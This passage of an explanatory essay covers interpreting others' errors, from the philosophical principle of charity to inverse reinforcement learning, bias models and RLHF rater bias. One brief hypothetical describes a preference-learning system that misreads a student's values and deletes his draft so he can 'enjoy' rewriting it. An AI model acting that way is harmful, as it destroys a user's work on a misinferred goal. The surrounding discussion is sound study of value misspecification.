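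Thagard and Nisbett admit that charity is easier to defend when we interpret choices, because some further desire might justify almost any choice. Omar's sister might work at the larger hospital, and he might enjoy cheering for it. Critics of betting experiments have similarly suggested that people who bet badly want amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true, but they want independent evidence. The offer of £1 would provide a little, since someone fond of one hospital might turn it down.

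Research on groups also gives only a first expectation about an individual. Thagard and Nisbett report that university students with no statistical training differ markedly in how well they reason about everyday problems of chance, and training improves people's reasoning significantly. An interpreter who learns that Omar has taken a good statistics course should be less confident that he thinks the bets are equal.

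Interpretation can't start with psychology, however, since psychologists are interpreters too. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, responds by dividing translation into stages. The translator follows the principle of charity in a rough first draft. She then uses the draft to explain what people believe and do, and revises it in light of her explanations. At that stage she no longer has to follow charity, and can ascribe irrational beliefs if the evidence supports them.

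A linguist studying the villagers who use one word for pebbles, sparks and stars might begin by assuming that they are right about nearby things, such as rain, oxen and pebbles. This gives her enough vocabulary to ask about the sky, and she learns that they judge the size of the stars by eye. She can then translate their remark as "the stars are small" and explain why they are wrong.

Henderson's more general rule, the principle of explicability, is to translate people in a way that ascribes to them beliefs and practices we can explain. Early on, the most explicable assumption is that people are right wherever mistakes are unlikely, so charity is a special case of the rule. The rule resembles the principle of humanity, but it also allows explicable mistakes that the interpreter would not make. One weakness is that the later explanations depend on the first draft, so a translator may never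 discover a mistake about something they thought too obvious to question when drafting.

### How do people really interpret each other?

In *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, Labinaz distinguishes charity as a description of successful interpretation from charity as a norm for it. Evidence about everyday practice bears mainly on the description. Such evidence matters more for the principle of humanity, because Grandy argued for it from what we do in practice.

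Children learn to attribute mistakes that fit another person's evidence. In the best-known test, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy puts some chocolate in one place and his mother moves it while he is out. Younger children tend to say that he will look for it where it is now. Older children say that he will look where he left it, so they attribute to him a false belief they don't share. Their answer fits the principle of humanity, but to reach it they need to allow only for what the boy has seen, not for any fault in his reasoning.

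In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) tested whether adults expect others to reason as they do. In their first study, 232 people read dialogues containing weak forms of argument, such as slippery slopes, and then testimony about a made-up medical product. On a scale from 0 to 100, some rated how convinced they were, and the rest rated how convinced a person in the dialogue should be. The two groups' averages were almost the same: 46.13 and 47.00 for the arguments, and 49.01 and 48.07 for the testimony.

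This is weaker evidence about expectations than it looks, because the second group said what the other person *should* think. Someone who expects most people to fall for a slippery slope could still say that they shouldn't. Also, nobody answered both questions, so the study compared only group averages.

In the second study, Madsen and colleagues examined what people expect others to think. A hundred British participants rated the expertise and trustworthiness of Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition. They also estimated how a staunch supporter of each man would rate him. They then heard that the politician backed a new economic policy and judged how appropriate it was, in their own view and in the supporter's. The researchers used the ratings of the politicians to calculate what each judgement would be if people revised their opinions by the rules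 of probability.

| Point of view | Expertise | Trustworthiness | Calculated judgement of the policy | Actual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, on Sunak | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Imagined supporter, on Sunak | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Participant, on Starmer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Imagined supporter, on Starmer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The calculation was somewhat too low in every case, but it was about as accurate for the imagined supporters as for the participants themselves. Lewis's formula would lead us to expect this, since it applies the same method to different starting points and reaches different conclusions. But participants may simply have assumed that staunch supporters like whatever their leader proposes. The study also can't distinguish the principle of humanity from a principle of charity that aims at rationality, since no participant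 had to attribute bad reasoning to anyone.

### Recognising a bad plan

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on bad planning. In the first, 20 people watched animations of a figure moving through a maze to fetch one of three coloured gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. The animation paused from time to time, and the viewers said which gem they thought the figure was after. The analysis included 18 of the 20 participants.

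In one animation, the figure wants the red gem, which is behind more than one door. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the next door. The viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer reach it.

Alanqary and colleagues compared these judgements with a standard model based on Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people make random errors but make worse ones less often. In this model, the red gem became *less* likely and the yellow one more likely when the first door opened, because yellow was now the only gem within reach. They also built a model of an agent that plans a limited number of steps ahead and occasionally makes a move it didn't intend. Its results, like the viewers' judgements, favoured the red gem.

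How often an interpreter expects an error can reverse the interpretation. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a figure is equally likely to want the red or the yellow gem, and that a figure after the yellow gem would open this door 10% of the time. If a figure after the red gem planned carefully, it might waste its key on this door only 2% of the time. Seeing the door open would then lower the probability that the figure wants the red gem from 50% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. If a figure after the red gem often failed to look ahead and opened the door 60% of the time, the probability would instead rise to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or about 86%.

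In the second experiment, people watched a figure stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The analysis covered 27 of the 32 participants. When the figure spelled "paer", viewers thought it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model gave more weight to words like "reap", which take fewer moves to reach from "paer". For this experiment, Alanqary and colleagues added another kind of mistake to their own model, a temporary confusion about the goal. Across all the animations, their model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

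Simpler models, however, did slightly better where the figure had only made a false step, and the Boltzmann model also did well when a bad plan with the blocks added only a move or two. People therefore seem to expect several kinds of mistake, but only a fairly serious one shows that random error isn't enough.

Viewers didn't always notice these mistakes consciously. When asked about the last animations they had seen, they detected a mistake, if there was one, 81% of the time in the maze and 70% of the time with the blocks. They correctly identified slips in carrying out a move only 20% of the time. So people can allow for an error without being able to say what it was. The results don't show whether the viewers imagined themselves in the maze or relied on general knowledge about planning, since either could have produced the same answers.

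### Do people expect too much rationality?

Other evidence suggests that people underestimate how far others depart from rational choice. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with several language models from 2024. The models first predicted how people had chosen in 9,831 pairs of gambles. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the option that had the higher expected value. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that option, but at only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

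They then gave the models an inference task that the psychologist Alan Jern and his colleagues had published in 2017. In one version, 43 people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking one sweet when you could have had two others shows a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. In the other version, which had 42 people, the items were electric shocks, and taking one shock rather than two shows very little about whether the chooser preferred that particular shock.

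People's rankings correlated with those of two models of rational inference, at 0.98 for both models on the sweets and at 0.90 and 0.93 on the shocks. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 on the sweets and 0.87 on the shocks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the language models share a human tendency to treat others as more rational than they are.

The sweets alone don't establish that tendency. In the maze, viewers could see a plan fail, but nothing in the list of choices suggested a mistake, so it was sensible to take each choice as a sign of what the chooser liked. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the gambles that the language models had predicted.

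David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2006 that where people avoid risks, they predict that others will avoid them too, but less strongly. Where people seek risks, they predict that others will have a weaker taste for risk. So people project their own attitudes onto others in a weaker form.

An interpreter who underestimates someone's caution can ascribe the wrong belief to her. Suppose Dana takes $5 for certain rather than a gamble that pays $12 if a coin lands heads. She believes the coin is fair, but she dislikes risk. An interpreter who expects her to go by average winnings must conclude that she puts the chance of heads below 5/12, or about 42%. He is wrong about what she believes, whether or not we count her caution as an error.

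More recent language models may behave differently. Bini and Jin (2026) gave leading models experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, the more advanced models gave more human-like answers, while in tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often answered rationally. But these were the models' own answers, and a model could answer rationally itself and still predict that people won't, just as Ines could learn what most people think about the hospitals.

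### Whose errors are the measure?

If we interpret others by what we would think in their place, our own errors and values seem to become the standard for everyone else. Suppose a surgeon who values survival above everything else meets a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If she projects her values onto him, she has to conclude that he doesn't believe the transfusion would save him. But he may firmly believe that it would, and think obeying God matters more. In that case, the surgeon gets his beliefs wrong because she has misjudged what he wants.

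In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects to Lewis's principle of charity, which assumes that Karl and his interpreters share a system of basic values. Piper doubts that people share such a system even with people in the next voting district, and cites the prevalence of xenophobia. Piper thinks the principle holds mainly within small, insulated communities, where people can understand each other without having to avoid politics, religion and sex. Lewis could stretch the idea of shared values until it covered everyone, but Piper thinks the principle would then be too weak to be worth stating. Piper allows that people may share desires for things like food and shelter.

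Such thin agreement can still help an interpreter. It led us to doubt that Karl hardly minded being poisoned, so we explained his meal by his limited experience of mushrooms. It helps much less with the patient because, although nearly everyone wants to live, people disagree about what they would give up to do so. Piper's criticism is therefore strongest where values conflict. In those cases, an interpreter needs to know something about the person's community or ask him.

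Piper also doubts that most people act rationally, even by a standard that allows for their poor information and limited powers of calculation, and mentions neurosis, weakness of will and impulsive behaviour. This is a problem for an interpreter who always looks for the action with the highest expected value, but less of a problem for one who follows the principle of humanity and so expects some impulsive behaviour.

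Errors can also be local. Thagard and Nisbett describe Ernest Gellner's work on the Berbers of central Morocco, who call certain men *agurram*. People generally believe that God selects these men, but the surrounding tribesmen actually select them by using their services. Gellner argues that the belief survives because of its role in social life. A visitor who tried to understand the Berbers by imagining herself in their place might never think of this explanation, and might look for a more sensible meaning of the word. Once she understands how the institution works, she can attribute the mistaken belief to them.

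Thagard and Nisbett consider the charge that judging other people's reasoning is elitist or ethnocentric. They reply that people's equal rights don't depend on their being equally good at reasoning. They also think that presuming everyone to be rational can be unkind, because when we assume that someone who disagrees with us or harms us is rational, we tend to suspect selfishness rather than a mistake. They judge reasoning by the best standards now available, which they expect to improve, and they also apply those standards to themselves.

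### Karl and others of his kind

Lewis's later view of Karl offers a less parochial standard. In a postscript to his 1974 article, published in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), Lewis calls his original way of posing the problem "unduly individualistic" and looks instead for the scheme that best interprets Karl's kind as a whole. Such a scheme assigns attitudes to physical states, and Karl has whatever attitudes it assigns to the states he is in.

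Lewis compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this model. In a faulty machine the same state might do something else. If we looked only at that machine, we would have no reason to say that it had the number in register 17, but he thinks we would rightly say that it did, because it is still a 58C.

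The boy who always gives 11 cents when he owes 13 might be a similar case. If he is in the state that in most people is the belief that they owe 13 cents, then he believes he owes 13 cents, however strangely the belief affects what he hands over, and even if nobody can imagine making his mistake. But Lewis insists that such cases be exceptional, since a state that rarely played the role of that belief wouldn't be that belief.

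This takes the interpreter's own mind out of the definition. It also partly answers Piper, because a scheme can specify which state is the desire for fame without implying that everyone is in that state. But Lewis still wants the scheme to satisfy the principle of charity as well as possible across the whole kind, and if people's values differ as much as Piper thinks, it can satisfy the principle only roughly.

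It may also be unclear which kind to use. Karl is a human being, but he also belongs to many narrower groups, and the best schemes for different groups might disagree about him. Lewis accepts that Karl's attitudes would then be partly indeterminate. We could credit him only with the attitudes on which the schemes agree or, more daringly, with all the attitudes that any of them assigns. Lewis also allows that human brains might differ so much that the relevant kind includes only Karl and the ways he might have been, in which case the postscript would change very little.

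The postscript is about what makes an interpretation correct, and an ordinary interpreter has no access to Karl's physical states. But if his attitudes depend partly on others of his kind, she has good reason to study those others, as the psychologist did before interpreting Omar. Such study matters most when the subject belongs to a kind very different from her own.

Imagining a person who gave the same answers as a language model is a poor guide to the model's mistakes, whether or not it has beliefs. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, people generalise about these models as they would about human experts, and the generalisations fail because the models don't show human patterns of expertise. A better model can do well enough on some questions to mislead people about how it will do on related ones.

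Under Grandy's rule, we would look for the pattern most similar to our own, but with a subject unlike us, even the closest match may be wrong. Henderson's principle of explicability is more suitable because it lets an interpreter ascribe errors she would never make herself, provided she can explain them. She would have to learn about those errors from the subject and others like it. Until then, she would have little to go on beyond a first draft of her interpretation, which assumed the subject was mostly right.

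## How do systems that learn preferences allow for expected errors?

Some computer systems also have to interpret people. A music service chooses songs based on what a listener has played, and a household robot might learn where its owner likes things by watching her tidy up. Neither starts with a list of the person's desires, so both have to infer them from behaviour. Their designers therefore need an assumption about how people's choices go wrong, which they have to write as a formula or train into a neural network.

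The best-known method, inverse reinforcement learning, grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a value to each outcome. For chess, it might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it's much harder to write one for driving considerately. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that a person's behaviour serves. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

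The inference often follows Bayes' rule. The system starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, called its prior. It multiplies each one by the probability that a person with that reward function would have behaved as this person did, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The term P(behaviour | reward function) is a model of human choice. In the maze with the coloured gems, for example, opening the first door was evidence for or against a preference for the red gem, depending on how often people in the model did not look ahead.

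*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the usual choice model, in which a person's behaviour is the best way to obtain her rewards, apart from some random noise, and she plans with a correct picture of how the world works.

### One walk, three assumptions

Suppose Nora values a café meal at 10 and a doughnut at 6, but she discounts anything she has to wait for. Something d steps away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value to her now. The café is two steps past the doughnut shop on the same road.

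| Where Nora is | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps before the shop | 6/5 = 1.2 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
| Two steps before the shop | 6/3 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 |
| At the shop door | 6 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

At the start, Nora prefers the café, so she phones to order a meal and sets out. Two steps from the doughnut shop she is undecided, and at the door she goes in and eats a doughnut. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. People may show it with money too, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but taking the $100 on day 30.

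A system that observes Nora's phone call and the doughnut has to infer how much she values each kind of food. Suppose it assumes that she always takes the best option according to a fixed reward function. Her order then implies that the meal is better, but her stop implies that the doughnut is. No such function fits both choices unless it rates the two options equally.

Steady discounting can't explain why Nora's preference reverses. If she took 10% off for each step of delay, the two extra steps to the café would always reduce the meal's value by 19%, so her preference would stay the same. The system has to infer either that she is indifferent or that its assumption is false. If it records only what she eats, it will infer that she prefers doughnuts.

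Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. It gives the probability that someone in situation s takes action a as

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes the action and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The number β, often called the rationality constant, measures how closely her choices follow those values. If β is 0, she picks at random. As β grows, she takes the best option more reliably. When there are two options, only the difference between their values matters. If β is 1 and the café is better by 4 (ignoring delay), she chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

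Under the true values, one of Nora's choices had a probability of 98% and the other 2%, so the chance of seeing both is about 0.018. If the meal and the doughnut were equally good, each choice would have a probability of 50%, and the chance of seeing both would be 0.25. Her walk is therefore about 14 times as likely under equal values as under the true ones.

Watching her for longer makes the inference worse, because she makes the same mistake every day. After five days, the odds in favour of equal values are more than 500,000 to 1. The system can keep the true values only by lowering β. With β at 0.1, it would predict that she chooses the café about 60% of the time wherever she is on the road, although her choices are entirely predictable.

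An explicit bias model specifies the pattern of the error. Suppose the system assumes that Nora discounts by 1/(1 + d) and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Let C be the value of the café meal and D the value of the doughnut. Her order implies that C/7 > D/5, and her stop implies that D > C/3, so C is between 1.4 and 3 times D. The system infers that she prefers the café, though she never gets there, and its range includes the true ratio of about 1.67.

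### Temptation or ignorance?

Nora's walk simplifies an example used in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) to test a system with explicit bias models. The paper distinguishes naive people, who expect their later selves to weigh things as they do now, from sophisticated people, who foresee how their preferences will change.

Nora is naive. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee that on the direct road she would give in at the shop door and get a doughnut, worth 1.2 to her at the start. If a back lane reached the café in seven steps, the sophisticated person would take it, because the meal would be worth 10/8, or 1.25. A system that assumed Boltzmann rationality could explain the extra step only as a random slip or a liking for the lane.

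Evans and colleagues' system compares many possible people. Each has a reward function, beliefs about which places are open, a strength of discounting and a level of random noise. Each is also naive, sophisticated or free of this kind of discounting. The system starts by treating all settings within fixed limits as equally likely, then calculates how probable the observed route would be for each possible person.

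The system can therefore infer preferences, false beliefs and time inconsistency together. Suppose someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. A strong liking for noodles helps to explain her route only if she thought the shop was open, so the system has to infer the desire and the belief as a pair.

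Evans and colleagues compared the system's inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

In another, 71 people without such background wrote their own explanations. Some suggested that the walker hadn't known about a nearer doughnut shop. The judges and the system agreed on the three best kinds of explanation for each route, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation.

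In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips on which the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The system calculated a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought the walker did. A version of the system that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

The match is weaker than the two figures suggest. The judges' figure had a 7-point margin of error, so it was consistent with an even split. The share of people who choose an answer also differs from one system's confidence in it. Human judges can share a mistake, such as expecting others to be as cautious as they are. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

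### Could a system learn the errors instead?

An explicit bias model covers only errors that its designers have thought of, and a wrong model can mislead the system that uses it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline. He underestimates how long the work will take, as people often do. He expects it to take two weeks, but he works through the night and still finishes late.

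A system that tried to explain a man's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys late nights of writing for their own sake. It might then delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn such errors from data. They described behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, and trained a neural network to imitate the planner. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward function fits any behaviour if one may choose the planner freely. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine both the reward function and the planner, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions.

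They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, since someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. So they added either that the person chooses almost perfectly or that the system knows the person's goal in some of the tasks.

They tested both versions with simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, with a reward or penalty on seven of the squares. Some of these demonstrators planned perfectly. Others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Every test used 8,000 demonstrations. In tests where the system was given some of the rewards, it received them for 7,000 demonstrations and had to infer them for the other 1,000. The score was the reward a good planner would obtain using the inferred values, as a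 share of the most it could have obtained.

| How the system treats the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the errors from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns errors and rewards together, starting from perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learns errors and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the errors worked better than making a fixed assumption about them, but it failed almost completely without either known rewards or a starting point close to perfect choice. The neural network also planned inaccurately. When the demonstrator chose perfectly, calculating plans exactly scored 98.1%, while the learning methods scored about 87%. Exact calculation scored 96.1% even for a naive demonstrator without noise, though it did not account for temptation.

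The scoring partly explains that last result. On these grids, a system could do well just by finding the best square, which a demonstrator usually reveals by ending up there. Someone like Nora, who never reaches the café, reveals less. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need both some flexibility to learn from data and some built-in knowledge of human biases.

### When errors reveal more than good choices

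*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) again used simulated people, to study how much a wrong assumption about people's errors harms a system's answers and whether people would be easier to understand if they made no errors. To check a system's answers about real people, the experimenters would have to know what those people valued, which they could find out only by making their own assumptions about people's errors.

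Chan and colleagues began with the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner can use to calculate the value V of each situation:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The sum covers every situation s′ that might come next. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Changing one part of the equation produces a particular error. Raising the probabilities of good outcomes makes the planner optimistic, and lowering γ makes it short-sighted. Replacing the maximum with an average that favours better actions gives Boltzmann rationality. Changes like these produced eight kinds of departure from perfect planning.

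They measured each inference by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the true reward function. A lower log loss is better. Suppose the café is in fact better for Nora by 4, but a system thinks it equally likely that the doughnut is better by 4. Its log loss is 0.69. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with β at 1 and sees only that she eats the doughnut, the probability it gives to the truth falls from 50% to 2%, and its log loss rises to about 4, which is worse than if it had ignored her choice and kept its prior.

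Chan and colleagues found the same problem in small random tasks with ten situations, two actions in each and 64 possible reward functions. Treating a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational could leave the system worse off than if it had kept its prior. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the choice model a system assumes and how people choose.

A roughly correct bias model often avoided most of the damage. If a system assumed that Nora discounts by 1/(1 + 2d), twice as steeply as she really does, it would infer that the meal is worth between 1.4 and 5 times as much to her as the doughnut. That range is too wide, but the system would still correctly infer that she prefers the meal. In the simulations, systems that assumed the right kind of error at the wrong strength, or that confused two forms of short-sightedness, often did much better than systems that assumed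 Boltzmann rationality.

An error that the system models correctly can reveal more than perfect choice would. If Nora never gave in to temptation, she would eat at the café every day, and her choices would show only that she values the meal more than the doughnut. Because she does give in, her choices also show that she values the meal less than three times as much as the doughnut. In the random tasks, for seven of the eight kinds of error, there was some strength of the error at which the system learned more from 30 observed steps than from 30 steps by a perfect planner. The exception was greater sensitivity to losses than to gains.

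Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward function. The system's log loss was 1.383, almost exactly the 1.386 it would get by giving all four functions equal probability. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, and otherwise merged. The log loss fell to 0.690, about the same as if the system had narrowed the four functions to two.

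These gains depend on knowing the error precisely, which is much easier in a simulation. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots, so that the error is known.

### Errors from a failing memory

Researchers have since added other kinds of error, though the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) describes methods for identifying and interacting with irrational agents as still limited. One approach assumes that people do the best they can with the memory and computing power they have. It derives their mistakes from those limits, so designers don't have to describe every bias separately.

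*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies this approach to forgetting. Someone who has forgotten where she left her phone may search several unlikely places. Each step can be sensible given what she remembers, even if it looks foolish to someone who saw her put the phone down.

Their simulated user moves through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top is correct, so the user has to look at the object, remember it and walk up. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The user then chooses the best route given what it still remembers.

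Changing θ alone produces quite different behaviour. With θ at 0, the user takes a quick look and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, it stays near the object to collect more sightings. At 0.7, it may forget the object on the way up and go back to check. At 1, it guesses without looking. An observer who assumed the user had a perfect memory might think that the user who went back liked being in the room.

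The system infers θ by testing eleven values between 0 and 1. For each value, it simulates many possible states of the user's memory, works out what a user with those memories would do, and gives more weight to the simulations that match the step it has just observed. The average error in its estimate had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. Some rates took longer to tell apart, since users with θ at 0.4 and 0.6 can behave alike.

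Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the user of the object, or take a larger penalty to tell the user where to go. It mostly left users alone when θ was 0.3 or lower. It gave moderately forgetful users reminders and some directions, and relied more on directions when θ was 0.9 or higher, because those users would probably forget a reminder at once.

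All these users were simulated, and both the user and the system knew how the maze worked. Zhu and colleagues think real memory is probably more complicated than their model. The system also knew that the user wanted to reach the correct arm, so it could infer the error from a known goal, while inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the goal. If the system had needed to infer both, it would have been harder to tell whether a user who turned back had forgotten the object or had lost interest in the reward.

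### Predicting choices with large trained models

Other researchers train a large model on records of human choices and let it learn the regularities itself. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contained about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

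Centaur is a version of Llama that was trained on the responses of 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Its average log loss for each response was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means that Centaur gave a typical response a probability of roughly 64%, while the psychologists' models gave it roughly 57%. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

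It also predicted choices in some experiments that were unlike those in its training data. One was a game with three options, while the training data included similar games with two options and with more than three. Its log loss on the three-option game was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for a specialised model fitted to the most similar experiment (lower is better).

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that this kind of prediction doesn't require such a large model. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion adjustable numbers, on the same data. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion, at predicting new participants in familiar experiments. Size mattered much more in 18 unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen did better than the best model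 without the extra training.

They also tested whether the models were just continuing patterns in each participant's earlier choices. When they hid the content of the problems and the feedback, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so the models had been using information about the task. But Oh and Gobet say that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated", and see them mainly as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues similarly that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

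The newest of these systems, Chiron, also predicts how individuals will answer questions. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and tested it on data that included about 1.4 million decisions. Given a person's writing or some of their answers, it predicts other answers that the researchers held back, such as how justifiable the person thinks it is to cheat on taxes. Its average accuracy across 29 domains was 0.504, while leading general-purpose language models scored between 0.393 and 0.418.

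Better prediction doesn't by itself reveal what people value. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker wants. A model trained on Nora's walks could learn that she orders a meal and then eats a doughnut, without learning which she values more. Inverse reinforcement learning requires an account of how a person with given values would choose, and a model that predicts choices directly from situations doesn't separate the person's values from their errors.

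Trained models can help researchers find explicit accounts of how people choose. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people compared two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert over the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, which scored 71.7, about as well as Centaur. A designer could use the new rule in a bias model because it specifies how the ratings affect the choice.

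### Biased ratings of language models

Developers also use a version of Boltzmann rationality to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual assumption is that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

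This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Developers normally keep β fixed, which treats every comparison as equally reliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research finding that differences between raters are systematic, not just noise. It also considers the possibility that the same rater's judgements shift systematically with her state while she works, and that the reward model learns these distortions.

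Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The system then sets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If t is 0.5 and k is 10, a comparison with D at 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D at 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. Three suspect comparisons would then count for much less than one that the judge trusts.

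Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training on these comparisons, the language model Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. That rate fell to about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, but rose to 67.6% after training with a varying β.

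The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the varying β improved the results by over 80 percentage points. For four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it tended to pick the wrong answer. No human raters took part, so the study doesn't show how well the judge would recognise the errors real raters make.

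The method also makes less use of biased choices than the bias model in Nora's case does. When β is close to 0, the formula gives a probability of about one half whatever the two answers are worth, so the comparison has almost no effect on the reward model. The system therefore largely ignores a suspect choice, while a model of hyperbolic discounting uses the doughnut to infer how much Nora values the café.

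Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that their biases may hide, and acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people chose. They defend doing so where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is strongest for questions about probability, where anyone can check the answer. It is harder to apply to Nora, because no one can calculate whether she was wrong to stop for a doughnut.

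## Are such systems applying the principle of humanity?

A bias model ascribes to Nora the mistake we would expect of someone at the door of a doughnut shop, which seems very like applying the principle of humanity. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't show what a person wants. Like Shah and colleagues, they divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which contains all of a person's rationality and bias. An interpreter sees only the actions and has to work out both, much as Davidson's listener had to work out both meaning and belief from one accepted sentence.

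Suppose Leo can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Leo chooses | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | takes whatever he values most | tea |
| −1 | +1 | takes whatever he values least | tea |
| 0 | 0 | takes tea whatever he values | tea |

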